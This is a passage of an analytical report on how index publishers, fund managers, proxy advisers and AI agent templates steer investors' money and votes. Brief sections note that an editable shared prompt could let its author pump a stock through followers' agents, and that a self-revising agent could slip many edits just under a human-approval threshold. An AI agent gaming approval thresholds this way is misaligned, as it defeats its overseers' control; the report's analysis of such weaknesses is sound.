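The rocket company SpaceX listed its shares on June 12, 2026, raising $75 billion at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion. Its float, the portion of listed shares free to trade, was only about 7 percent at first, according to Euronext. Several publishers had rules that would have excluded such a new company or one with such a small float.

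| Index | Rule before 2026 | Rule when SpaceX listed | SpaceX joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Wait of at least three months, float of at least 10 percent | 15 trading days, no minimum float | July 7 |
| Russell US indexes | New listings added quarterly | Five trading days, with 12 months to reach a 5 percent float | June 26 |
| MSCI global indexes | 10 trading days for large listings | Unchanged | June 29 |
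| CRSP US Total Market | Fast track for large listings | Unchanged | Five days after listing |
| S&P 500 | 12 months of trading, a record of profits, float of at least 10 percent | Unchanged | Not admitted |

MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) dates its fast-track rule to 2007, and Morningstar dates the CRSP rule to 2011. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, by contrast, changed their rules. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) explains that clients had asked for faster entry because they expected several very large listings. No listing in the previous five years would have met the new threshold.

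Nasdaq also changed how it weights companies with a small float. It used to weight any company above the 10 percent minimum by all its listed shares. Nasdaq (2026) first proposed to count small-float companies at up to five times their float, then settled on three times after consulting investors. Quartz (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that funds tracking the index would buy $4.3 billion of SpaceX shares when the company joined. If that is right, each multiple of the float accounts for about $1.4 billion, and the change from five to three reduced the funds' purchases by almost $3 billion.

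These figures are rough. Quartz also reports that products tied to the index hold about $800 billion and that J.P. Morgan expected SpaceX to have a weight of 1.3 percent. Together, these numbers imply purchases of $10.4 billion, so the estimates must use different assumptions.

In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting the S&P 500's waiting period to six months and exempting the largest companies from its profit and float requirements. In its June 2026 results, the company rejected all three changes because it held that size alone should not earn an exception. It did relax the float rule for its total-market indexes. SpaceX could not meet the profit requirement because it had lost $4.94 billion in 2025.

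The S&P 500 decision involved less money than SpaceX's valuation suggests, because the index weights companies by their float. The index's publisher estimates that a company with a $100 billion float would make up 0.179 percent of the index. Morningstar put SpaceX's float at $109.2 billion, which implies a weight of about 0.195 percent. If funds with $5 trillion track the index, they would have bought just under $10 billion of shares. Even under the proposed rules, they could not have done so before December.

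SpaceX and its early shareholders gained most clearly from fast entry into the indices, because funds had to buy from a small supply of shares. Yu (2026), in *Early Inclusion of SpaceX in Major Indices Sparks Warning of 'Reflexive Loop'*, cites a forecast that index funds would hold about 30 percent of the float within 15 days. SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they did not trade below $147.11 through July 7. An index fund that bought on the market by then therefore paid at least 9 percent more than the offering price. The funds might have paid more if they had waited, so this doesn't show that early entry hurt them.

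Nasdaq gained too, because it runs a stock exchange as well as an index. According to The Rio Times, SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the Nasdaq-100 a condition of listing on Nasdaq instead of the New York Stock Exchange. *IPO & (Almost) Immediate Index Inclusion* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that SpaceX's advisers had approached the major index publishers about joining their indexes sooner. Nasdaq's stated reason for allowing early entry was that the index should represent its market, and most of the professional investors it consulted agreed.

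Index funds keep buying SpaceX shares as the company's insiders become free to sell, because a larger float gives SpaceX a larger weight in the index. *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a routine reweighting in September, which the funds' investors did not have to approve, raised the funds' holdings again.

### Target-date funds

A target-date fund is a retirement fund for people who plan to stop working around a certain year. Its manager writes a schedule, called a glide path, for moving the money from shares to bonds as that year approaches. Many American employers use these funds as the default in their 401(k) plans, so these schedules set the level of risk for millions of savers who did not choose it.

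The fund also trades whenever markets move. Take a $100 billion fund with a target of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. If shares rise by 10 percent and bonds don't change, the fund has $66 billion in shares and $40 billion in bonds. Sixty percent of the new $106 billion total is $63.6 billion, so the fund sells $2.4 billion of shares and buys bonds. In general,

shares sold = *V* × *w* × (1 − *w*) × *r*,

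where *V* is the fund's value before the change, *w* is the target for shares and *r* is the amount by which shares outperform bonds, as long as only one of the two prices moves. The fund would also sell $2.4 billion of shares if bonds *fell* by 10 percent and shares stayed the same. A shock to the bond market can therefore push down share prices even when nothing has happened to the companies.

The glide path itself moves money more slowly. A schedule that cuts stocks from 90 to 50 percent of a fund over 25 years lowers them by 1.6 points a year, or $1.6 billion for a $100 billion fund. A single 10 percent rise in the stock market would make the 60/40 fund sell $2.4 billion.

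The economists Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun found in "Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics" (2023) that this rebalancing affects markets. When stocks did well, target-date funds withdrew money from the stock funds they held. Stock funds usually attract money after good returns, so these withdrawals made their funding steadier. When the market rose strongly, stocks with more indirect ownership by target-date funds had lower returns than other stocks. They suggest that further growth in target-date funds could dampen stock market swings while spreading shocks between stocks and bonds.

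These trades counteract the herding that regulators fear from AI agents, because the funds sell what has just gone up. But that effect depends on the rule, and the same savers would have amplified price swings if their rule had been to buy whatever rose last month.

A manager can predict which way the fund will trade but cannot redirect a given day's trades without breaking its own rule. It has much more freedom when it revises the schedule. In 2015 Vanguard announced that it would raise foreign shares from 30 to 40 percent of the stock holdings in its target-date funds. In a fund with 60 percent in stocks, that change moves $6 billion from American to foreign shares for every $100 billion invested. Savers can leave, but Swedish pension savers tended to stay after their default fund began to borrow, which suggests that few would.

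### Model portfolios

A model portfolio is a list of funds and percentages that an asset manager publishes for financial advisers to copy. An adviser might put 300 clients into the same model and apply each update to all of them. Advisers save time on research, and the manager influences money in accounts it does not run.

In early 2023 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, reduced the share of a popular model portfolio held in its biggest sustainable fund, and several billion dollars left the fund within a few months. Much of the money left because of this one change, although the withdrawals looked like a sudden loss of interest in sustainable investing.

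Asset managers often charge nothing for a model portfolio and earn their money from the funds in it. This gives them the same incentive to favor their own funds that the companies that draw up 401(k) menus have. In February 2025, BlackRock added its own bitcoin fund to some of its models at 1 to 2 percent. At 1 percent, $100 million of every $10 billion that follows such a model goes into the fund.

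Clients don't necessarily lose when a model is filled with in-house funds, because BlackRock also sells some of the cheapest funds available. A better test, which Pool and colleagues applied to 401(k) menus, is whether an author keeps its own weak funds longer than a rival's. An adviser who copies a model can replace a weak fund, while most 401(k) savers need their employer to do it. But changing the model means doing some of the work that the adviser wanted to avoid.

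### Shared templates and copied prompts

Owners of AI agents can easily share investment strategies as prompts. They can paste a stranger's prompt into almost any agent, and Robinhood's planned Loops feature would let them run it repeatedly. If 40,000 owners with $1,250 each adopt the same prompt, its author will have shaped how $50 million is invested, despite having no license, fund or clients.

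A template's author has more influence when the template is more precise. Two models could follow the instruction "Buy high-quality technology companies" and buy different stocks, so the model provider also influences what gets bought when a template is that vague.

It also matters whether owners copy the text or link to it. An owner who pastes a prompt into an agent keeps that version even if the author later changes it. If the agent instead reads its instructions from a page that the author can edit, the author can change what every follower buys next, and has effective control in the full sense if owners don't check the page. A dishonest author could buy shares in a small company, add the company to the page and sell to the followers as their agents push the price up.

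Even a template written in good faith can cause trouble if many agents follow it at once. Suppose the 40,000 agents each hold a tenth of their money in one small company, and the template's rule is to sell when the share price falls by 5 percent. Such a fall would put $5 million of shares up for sale at the same time, which is more than the value of shares traded in a day for some small companies.

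### A written policy for 44 agents

Large institutions already write down how others should invest their money. A pension fund's investment policy statement sets the fund's goals, permitted investments and risk limits. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) use such a statement to govern 44 AI agents that together decide how to divide a portfolio among 18 types of investment. All three co-founded Altbridge, a New York firm, so they probably have a commercial interest in the approach.

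One agent first judges the state of the economy. Others estimate the return on each type of investment, and another 21 each build a portfolio using a different method, such as weighting investments equally or minimizing risk. These 21 review and rank one another's proposals. A final agent, named after the role of chief investment officer (CIO), combines the proposals and writes a memo for the board.

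The policy has two hard limits. The agents can use only the 18 permitted types of investment, and the portfolio's tracking error cannot exceed 6 percent. Tracking error measures how far the portfolio's returns stray from a benchmark of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. The targets for returns, volatility and the largest tolerable loss are soft, so the agents can miss them if they explain why. In a trial run in March 2026, the portfolio's expected volatility was 7.5 percent, below the target range of 8 to 12 percent. In a simulation of the years since 1996, its worst fall was 25.6 percent, slightly more than the 25 percent target.

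The hard limits left the agents a lot of room. The portfolio's tracking error was only 2.4 percent, well under half of what the policy allowed, yet it held 44.9 percent in shares instead of the benchmark's 60. In a $10 billion fund, that difference is about $1.5 billion. The policy did not require this allocation, so much of the control must lie in the documents below the policy.

Every agent covering shares uses the same "skill file," a set of written instructions for settling on an expected return. For US growth shares, a weighted average of several methods gave 8.2 percent a year, and the agent cut it to 6.2 percent. Ang and colleagues attribute this skepticism about expensive shares to the agents' judgment instead of a fixed rule. However, the skill file in their appendix includes an instruction to favor valuation-based methods late in an economic cycle, or when shares cost more than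 30 times earnings. The first agent had judged the economy to be late in its cycle, and growth shares cost about 31 times earnings on one measure. Whoever wrote the file had therefore set the direction of the cut before the agent chose its size.

The rule for combining proposals mattered more than the agents' votes. The method they ranked first received 3.1 percent of the weight in the final mix, while the one they ranked 19th received 11.1 percent, the largest share. The CIO agent had picked a formula that favors portfolios close to the average of all 21. Ang and colleagues defend this as a cautious choice when returns are hard to predict. A board that read only the ranking would misunderstand what determined the portfolio.

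Another agent compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' code and instructions. It cannot edit the policy or the files that enforce it, and a person must approve any change above a certain size. The system logs smaller changes. If the threshold were a shift of half a percentage point in the allocation to shares, ten changes just below it could move the allocation by almost 5 points without approval, or nearly $500 million in a $10 billion fund.

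CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, warns that small edits to instructions can have disproportionate effects, that one misreading of the policy could spread through every later step, and that agents built on the same model tend to endorse each other's work. These warnings come from research on other systems, so they are reasons to test this one, not evidence that it failed. Ang and colleagues accept that shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet." They recommend using models from several providers alongside ordinary optimization software.

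### What holds rule-writers back

Index publishers depend on the fund managers who pay to use their indices. FTSE Russell kept its minimums for float and voting rights because too few of the investors it consulted supported relaxing them, and Nasdaq reduced its weighting multiple after similar feedback. The savers whose money is invested are not usually the publishers' customers. Several individual investors told Nasdaq that fast entry could push index funds into overvalued companies, but Nasdaq still adopted it. S&P Dow Jones Indices states that responses to its consultations do not bind its committee.

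Rivalry between index publishers can weaken standards, but it can also protect investors. Some who wanted Nasdaq to admit companies even faster pointed to other indices that do so within five to ten days. The S&P 500's different rules, however, let investors avoid SpaceX, at least for a while. New publishers mostly compete on price because they lack the brands and histories of the big three. An asset manager could write its own index, but investors might suspect it of choosing companies for its own benefit.

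Publishing a rule lets outsiders check whether its author followed it, but doesn't settle who should answer for the rule. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), an advocacy group, said that if S&P adopted its proposed exceptions, regulators should reconsider whether index publishers are investment advisers.

A published rule also lets other traders act first. When a publisher announces that a company will join an index in five days, a hedge fund can buy the shares and sell them to the index funds at a higher price. A popular agent template has the same weakness. An owner can read it in a minute, which nobody can do with a model's training, but a trader can also read it to learn the price at which 40,000 agents will sell.

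## Index funds and the concentration of shareholder votes

An index publisher decides which companies an index fund owns, but the fund's manager usually decides how to vote the shares. If a saver puts $10,000 into the fund and one company makes up 6 percent of the index, $600 of that money goes into the company. The company never sends the saver a ballot, because the saver owns part of the fund, which holds the shares in its own name.

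A "stewardship" team at the management firm casts the votes, usually for hundreds of funds at once. Most votes are to elect directors. Others include advisory votes on executive pay, known as "say on pay," and votes on shareholder proposals, such as a request for a report on carbon emissions. Savers rarely think about voting when they choose a fund, so they give up the vote without really deciding to.

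These teams are small for the number of votes they cast. BlackRock's index-fund team has more than 60 people, according to the company's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). In the year to June 2026, the team voted on 154,110 proposals at 12,296 companies, or about 2,500 proposals per person. It met with 2,018 companies, which made up about 70 percent of the value of clients' shares, and voted at more than 10,000 others without a meeting. The team presumably decides most of those votes by following written guidelines.

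### Shares owned and votes cast

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, are known as the Big Three. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Illian, 2026) puts their combined holdings at 15 to 16 percent of the S&P 500, while *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) gives roughly 20 percent of the US stock market. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that the three held an average of 20.5 percent of each S&P 500 company in 2017, up from 5.2 percent in 1998. Illian's lower figure probably reflects a different way of counting, since money has kept flowing into index funds.

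The Big Three are often said to be the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies. That figure comes from a 2017 paper that used 2015 data and treated the three firms as a single holder. Illian puts the figure at over 75 percent but does not say whether he also combined them. Adding the stakes together makes sense only to the extent that the three firms vote the same way.

The Big Three's share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock, because many other shareholders don't vote. If a manager votes all its shares,

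share of votes cast = share of stock owned ÷ share of all stock voted.

Individual investors voted 28 percent of their shares in 2025 and institutions voted 76.6 percent, according to figures published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025). If individuals own 30 percent of a company and institutions own the rest, shareholders vote 62 percent of the stock, and managers with 20 percent of the stock cast 32 percent of the votes. Illian cites a study in which institutions voted about 91 percent of their shares, which would reduce the managers' share of the votes to 28 percent.

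Bebchuk and Hirst estimated in 2019 that the Big Three cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. According to Illian, their later work found that BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20 percent of the votes in 2021 while holding about 12 percent of the shares. That would require turnout below 60 percent, lower than Illian's own turnout figures suggest, so the two percentages may come from different samples.

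### The dispute over the Big Three's power

In a 2018 paper, "The Problem of Twelve," the Harvard law professor John Coates predicted that about twelve people would soon have practical power over most American public companies, because index funds were growing and a few firms dominated the business.

The 88 percent figure comes from "Hidden Power of the Big Three?" (2017), by Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo. They found that each firm coordinates its funds' votes centrally and that the three generally voted with management, except in director elections. But they argued that votes show only part of the firms' power. Fund managers can press for changes in private meetings, and company executives may do what they think their largest shareholders want without being asked. This is plausible but hard to test, because shareholder votes can look the same at a company that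 anticipates its shareholders' wishes and at one that ignores them.

Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that index-fund managers spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to boards. Suppose a manager's funds own 7 percent of a $10 billion company, and the manager could raise the company's value by 1 percent, or $100 million, by pressing for a better board. The funds' investors would gain $7 million. At a fee of 0.05 percent, the manager would earn an extra $3,500 a year, which wouldn't cover much staff time. The manager may also want to run the company's 401(k) plan, which is a reason not to annoy its executives.

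Other law professors think the incentives are better than this. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in 2019 that savers can leave index funds for actively managed ones, so index-fund managers have a reason to care how the companies they hold perform. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock pointed out in 2020 that the largest managers still have more to gain from an informed vote than almost any other shareholder. A manager can also apply what it learns about one issue, such as takeover defenses, at thousands of companies.

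Researchers also disagree about how index funds affect corporate governance. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim found in 2016 that companies with more index-fund ownership had more independent directors and fewer takeover defenses. In 2022, Davidson Heath and colleagues found that index funds were more likely than active funds to side with management on contentious issues, and found little evidence that they monitored companies effectively in other ways.

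Fund managers who defer to a company's board are still using their power. If managers with a quarter of the votes always support the board, a challenger needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to win. If those managers didn't vote, the challenger would need only half.

### What the voting record shows

The voting record from 2025 mostly supports Bebchuk and Hirst. Dissident nominees are board candidates whom outside investors put forward against the board's own. Goswami, citing the data company Diligent, reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6 percent of dissident nominees at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks. State Street voted for 11 percent and BlackRock for 14 percent.

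These percentages don't show how many dissidents deserved to win. Boards tend to settle when they expect to lose, so the contests that reach a vote may be those in which the dissidents have the weaker case. Comparable percentages for 2026 would mean little because so few contests went to a vote. Among companies worth at least $250 million, only one had done so by June 1, and the dissident won (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, 2026). Six other contests settled, and the dissident gained at least one board seat in five of them. Crozier and colleagues, who work for Innisfree, a firm that companies hire to win shareholder votes, attribute the settlements largely to uncertainty about how investors will vote. The Big Three can therefore affect who sits on a board even when a contest never reaches a vote.

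Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, written for the research firm Morningstar, covers votes at more than 500 large and medium-sized US companies. In the 2025 season, the Big Three backed an average of 98.7 percent of management's resolutions. Forty smaller American managers backed about 95 percent, and eight European ones 91.9 percent. The gap was much wider on shareholders' resolutions, which won 7.5 percent support from the Big Three, 28.8 percent from the smaller American managers and 46.7 percent from the Europeans.

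Managers' votes differ most on executive pay. Illian found that Vanguard supported 97.6 percent of American say-on-pay proposals in the year to June 2025, State Street 96.6 percent and BlackRock 94.0 percent. The British manager Legal & General supported only 9 percent. One of its rules is to oppose the pay plan at any S&P 500 company whose chief executive earns more than 300 times the median employee's pay and whose shares have lagged the index over three years. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which campaigns against excessive pay, commissioned Illian's research, but the votes come from the managers' own filings with the SEC. Legal & General may be too strict, so its low support for pay plans doesn't necessarily show greater care.

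The Big Three don't always agree. Only one activist campaign in 2025 won support from all three, according to Goswami. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that State Street voted against 10.7 percent of directors in 2025, more than twice Vanguard's rate. Morningstar (2026) describes voting by the 50 largest American managers as "the opposite of coordinated activity," but it bases this on differences between the ten largest and the other 40, so the top ten could still vote alike.

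BlackRock usually supports company boards, but it does oppose some. By its own figures, it voted with management on about 88 percent of proposals worldwide in the year to June 2026. It supported 94 percent of director elections in the Americas and about 89 percent in the rest of the world. It withheld support from directors at 1,819 companies because it judged their boards insufficiently independent. In one example BlackRock chose for its report, it backed two candidates nominated by minority shareholders at Klabin, a Brazilian paper company. Both won, which doubled the number of independent directors to four out of 14.

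BlackRock almost always defers to management on environmental and social matters. It supported one of 318 such shareholder proposals, compared with 87 of 664 on governance. It said many were too demanding or duplicated what companies already did. Most other shareholders also voted no, and median support for environmental and social proposals in the United States fell from 10.4 to 6.7 percent in a year. BlackRock also rejected all 61 proposals to roll back companies' environmental or social efforts.

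Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that average support for shareholder proposals as a whole rose from 24.3 to 27.9 percent in the 2026 season, while the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47 percent. With fewer of the least popular proposals on the ballot, the average could have risen even if no investor had changed its mind.

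The Big Three have used their votes against a company's board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated candidates for the oil company's board and won three seats. The Big Three supplied much of the voting power.

### Common ownership and the coal lawsuit

The same few managers own large stakes in competing companies. If United Airlines cuts fares to take passengers from Delta, a fund that owns both may gain little, because Delta loses some of what United gains. According to the theory of common ownership, such shareholders weaken competition even if they never ask for higher prices. In a 2018 study, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership made US airline tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive.

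Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone challenged that result in 2022. They found that the link with prices came from airlines' market shares, which Azar and his co-authors' measure combines with ownership. Critics also question how the effect would work, since fund managers earn only a tiny fee on any extra profit and airline executives set fares without consulting them. The evidence is too contested to show that index funds raise prices, though it has given lawyers a theory to use.

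In November 2024, Texas led a group of Republican-run states in suing the Big Three. The states allege that the managers, which owned shares in competing coal companies, joined climate groups and made pledges that amounted to an illegal agreement to restrict coal production. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in 2025, according to *Attorney General Marshall Forces Wall Street Giant to Pay 29.5 Million* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

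Vanguard settled the states' coal lawsuit in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit, and State Street told ESG Dive that it was "baseless and without merit." NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* reported that the case was in discovery, when each side collects evidence, and that a trial was planned for 2028.

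The money matters little to a firm of Vanguard's size, but the *Settlement Agreement* (2026) also restricts how it can use its votes. For five years Vanguard cannot nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals, or pressure a company by threatening to sell its shares. It cannot urge any company to cut carbon emissions. Its staff must begin each meeting with a company by explaining that Vanguard's funds do not intend to influence the company's strategy or control. Crozier and colleagues say that these terms largely match what the industry already did. The terms still formally limit how one firm can use the votes of millions of savers, who had no part in the negotiations.

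### How political pressure changed the managers

Texas had already used state contracts to put pressure on companies. A 2021 state law bars public bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and the state blacklisted BlackRock over its use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. Texas lifted the ban in the summer of 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the company's long effort to regain favor, which has since included a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades.

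State Street removed references to board diversity from its voting policy for the 2026 proxy season and reduced the sustainability disclosures it expects from companies, as BlackRock and Vanguard had already done, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season*.

A change in federal guidance affected private meetings too. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can file a short disclosure form, Schedule 13G, as long as it does not try to influence who controls the company. Otherwise it must file the more demanding Schedule 13D. In 2025 the SEC indicated that a manager could lose the right to use the short form by pressing a company for changes and making its vote depend on the response. Crozier and colleagues say that this has discouraged contact between companies and index funds. Ahmadi (2026), who advises companies on shareholder votes, reports in *2026 Proxy Season* that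 investors now listen more and give less prescriptive feedback. The Big Three's hidden power has probably shrunk if it works through private meetings.

It is harder to say how much of the change in voting came from this pressure. In Stewart's figures, the Big Three's support for management rose from 96.0 percent in 2023 to 98.0 percent in 2024 and 98.7 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came before the coal lawsuit and the SEC's guidance, so neither can explain that part. The earlier political campaign against ESG might explain it, but support could also have risen because companies nominated better directors or improved their pay plans.

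The managers have also split their stewardship teams, according to *The “Big Three” Shift Approach to Stewardship* (2025), a memo from Wachtell, a law firm that advises companies. BlackRock has one team for index funds and another for active funds. State Street created a separate team for clients who want a sustainability policy, and Vanguard planned to divide its team between two subsidiaries in 2026. Each team makes its own decisions, so a manager with 8 percent of a company could end up with two blocs of 4 percent, both below the SEC's threshold.

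BlackRock's split is much less even. Index funds and similar accounts hold more than 90 percent of its clients' public shares, so if those clients own 7 percent of a typical company, the index side still has about 6.5 percent. The 2026 voting season was the first in which all three firms had separate teams. Crozier and colleagues found that the two teams at each firm often voted the same way, but they expect the teams' policies to differ more over time.

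### Passing the vote back to savers

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors decide how to vote the shares behind their holdings. An investor normally chooses a voting policy once, and the manager applies it to that investor's portion of the fund at every company meeting. If a fund owns a million shares of a company, and investors with 3 percent of the fund have chosen to vote with the company's board, the fund casts 30,000 votes as the board recommends. The manager's stewardship team decides how to cast the votes of investors who made no choice.

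The option has spread quickly. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, with over 400,000 shareholders enrolled. These figures come from Broadridge, which runs much of the voting system. They can't cover everyone, since Vanguard alone reported 507,000 participants in September.

Vanguard had only 82,000 participants in 2025 (Vanguard, 2026). Over the same period, the money involved rose from $9 billion to $151 billion. Nearly 80 retirement plans have joined, and large plans probably account for much of that growth. The $151 billion is less than 4 percent of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible funds. ESG Dive reports that more than 20 million investors were eligible at the end of 2025, so about one in 40 takes part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reports a similar share in an early pilot, in which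 2 percent of eligible investors signed up.

The table shows which policies Vanguard's participants picked, as a percentage of the money that they had invested.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 17 | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Vanguard funds' own policy | 36 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Not offered | Not offered | 23 | 22 |
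| Glass Lewis ESG | 45 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Mirror voting | Not offered | Not offered | 1 | 1 |
| Do not vote | 2 | 2 | Not offered | Not offered |

Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis are proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The ESG policy's fall from first place to fourth does not show that savers changed their minds, because Vanguard added options in 2025 and most of the 2026 participants were new. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38 percent of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80.

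Pass-through voting has taken little power from Vanguard's stewardship teams so far. If the percentages in the table apply to all $151 billion, savers with $42 billion actively chose the Vanguard policy. The remaining $109 billion is 2.7 percent of the eligible money. More than half of that is under a policy of voting with company boards, as Vanguard nearly always does. The ESG policy, which is more likely to result in votes against a board, covers about $18 billion, or less than half a percent of the eligible money. Crozier and colleagues also say that pass-through voting has not meaningfully changed the outcome of the Big Three's voting.

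Institutions use the option to direct their votes more than individuals do. At the end of June 2026, BlackRock's clients could direct the votes on $3.96 trillion of index investments, and clients with $923 billion (23 percent) did so. BlackRock opened its program to institutions three years before it admitted individuals, and a pension fund may already have staff and a voting policy. Some institutions can apply their own policy. BlackRock also offers 16 ready-made policies from proxy advisers, including two for Catholic investors and two for union pension funds.

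The settlement with the states requires Vanguard to make reasonable efforts to expand its program by June 2027 to investors in funds that together hold at least half of its US share investments. Vanguard must also keep the option of voting with management, which it already offered. The company plans to extend the program to all its US stock index funds in 2027.

Wider use might not make boards more accountable. *When the index manager stops being your proxy*, from UAO Research (2026), points out that a board may find it easier to ignore many small holders with different policies than a single manager with a large stake. A saver who takes back a vote gains a say, but savers as a group could lose bargaining power with companies.

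### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

Index funds and AI agents both let a few firms make choices for millions of people, who rarely revisit those choices. Vanguard gives some investors an option to take back control, but about 39 in 40 of them have not used it, which suggests that the option alone does little. Officials can also influence a few firms more easily than millions of investors. The states sued three managers to change how those firms deal with thousands of companies. Similarly, one government order to Anthropic stopped every agent that ran on two of its models.

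The main difference from index funds is that investors keep their votes when an AI agent buys stock for them. The model provider can influence which companies the money goes to but can't vote on their directors. An index fund's manager votes on directors but can't sell a company's stock while the company stays in the index. Agents can sell at any time, so they could put pressure on a company through its share price if enough of them acted together.

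The Big Three are also easier to check than model providers. They have to disclose how their funds vote, which let Stewart and Illian compare them, and Vanguard has agreed to publish its votes at least four times a year. Model providers publish no similar record of what their models tell owners to buy.

An agent can still shift votes by choosing a fund. If it sells $5,000 of individual stocks and buys an index fund, the owner's votes go to the fund's manager, even though nobody gave the agent voting instructions. Agent accounts are too small for this to matter yet, but chatbot advice reaches many more people. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, people who followed GPT-5.2's advice held nearly all their stocks in diversified funds. That may be best for their savings, and it would also give fund managers more votes.

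Owners who keep individual stocks may not use their votes either. Individual investors left 72 percent of their shares unvoted in 2025, which gave more weight to the managers who did vote. An agent that trades often could leave its owner with no vote. A company gives the vote to whoever holds the share on a set date, usually several weeks before the meeting.

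## Who writes the voting policy: proxy advisers, standing instructions and AI

The largest fund managers write their own voting policies. Many smaller ones rely on a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis, which recommends how to vote on each item and can also submit the ballots. The advisers don't own the shares whose votes they influence.

### How proxy advisers gained their influence

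Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, described the rise of proxy advisers in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. In 1988 the Department of Labor told pension managers that voting shares was part of managing them, and that they had to vote solely for savers' benefit. The SEC adopted a rule on the same principle in 2003, but said then that a manager could skip a vote that would cost the client more than it was worth. Managers still came to treat voting on everything as the safe course, and buying recommendations was cheaper than hiring analysts.

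Daly said that the SEC had contributed to this. In 2004 its staff sent letters to ISS and a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones, indicating that a manager could avoid a conflict of interest by leaving the vote to an outside adviser. For example, a manager that also runs a company's retirement plan could point to the adviser's recommendation if accused of voting to please the executives. Managers then began to leave routine votes to advisers even where they had no conflict, and Daly conceded that the SEC did not step in quickly enough. The SEC has since withdrawn the letters.

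Many managers now follow an adviser's recommendations by default, though they can override them. Daly noted that overriding any default takes a lot of effort. He gave the example of quantitative funds, which choose shares by formula and often consider board elections irrelevant to their strategy. Many of them vote by an adviser's default because it seems safer than not voting. Defaults therefore affect professionals as well as savers who never look at their accounts.

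### How many votes a recommendation moves

ISS and Glass Lewis together have over 90 percent of the proxy advice market, according to the political scientist Andrew Hall in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points.

The effect of a recommendation is hard to separate from the reasons for it. If ISS opposes a director who skipped half the board's meetings, many shareholders would have voted against that director anyway. In a 2010 study of uncontested director elections, Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan adjusted for such reasons and estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted only 6 to 10 percent of the votes. In 2016, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a much larger effect on votes about executive pay. They compared companies just above and just below a cutoff for shareholder returns.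 ISS had examined pay more closely below the cutoff, so those companies got more negative recommendations than nearly identical companies just above it. A negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points.

ISS can decide more votes if the larger estimate is right. A pay plan that would otherwise get 70 percent support would pass if it lost 8 percentage points but fail if it lost 25. The two studies covered different kinds of votes in different years, so they could both be right.

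Even if the larger estimate is right, some of that influence comes from ISS's clients, because ISS surveys investors before it revises its policies. Large clients can also have ISS apply a policy they wrote themselves. Critics respond that the standard policies treat very different companies alike, and that ISS has a conflict of interest because it also sells consulting to companies. A small manager may still have no better option, since a firm with ten employees votes at many of the same companies as BlackRock.

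### The campaign against the advisers

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers. According to Daly, the order directs the SEC's chairman to consider making them register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also requires the SEC to examine whether a manager breaches its duty to clients by following a proxy adviser's recommendations on diversity or environmental matters for nonfinancial reasons.

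The order also raises the question of when managers that follow the same adviser become a "group" under securities law, whose members' holdings count together toward the 5 percent disclosure threshold. If habitually following ISS counted as acting together, eleven managers with half a percent each would exceed the threshold, even if they had never spoken. This possibility gives managers a reason to show that they make their own decisions.

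At the state level, Florida's attorney general has sued both firms, alleging that they worked environmental and social demands into most of their recommendations. Glass Lewis had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027 and help each client apply its own policy instead.

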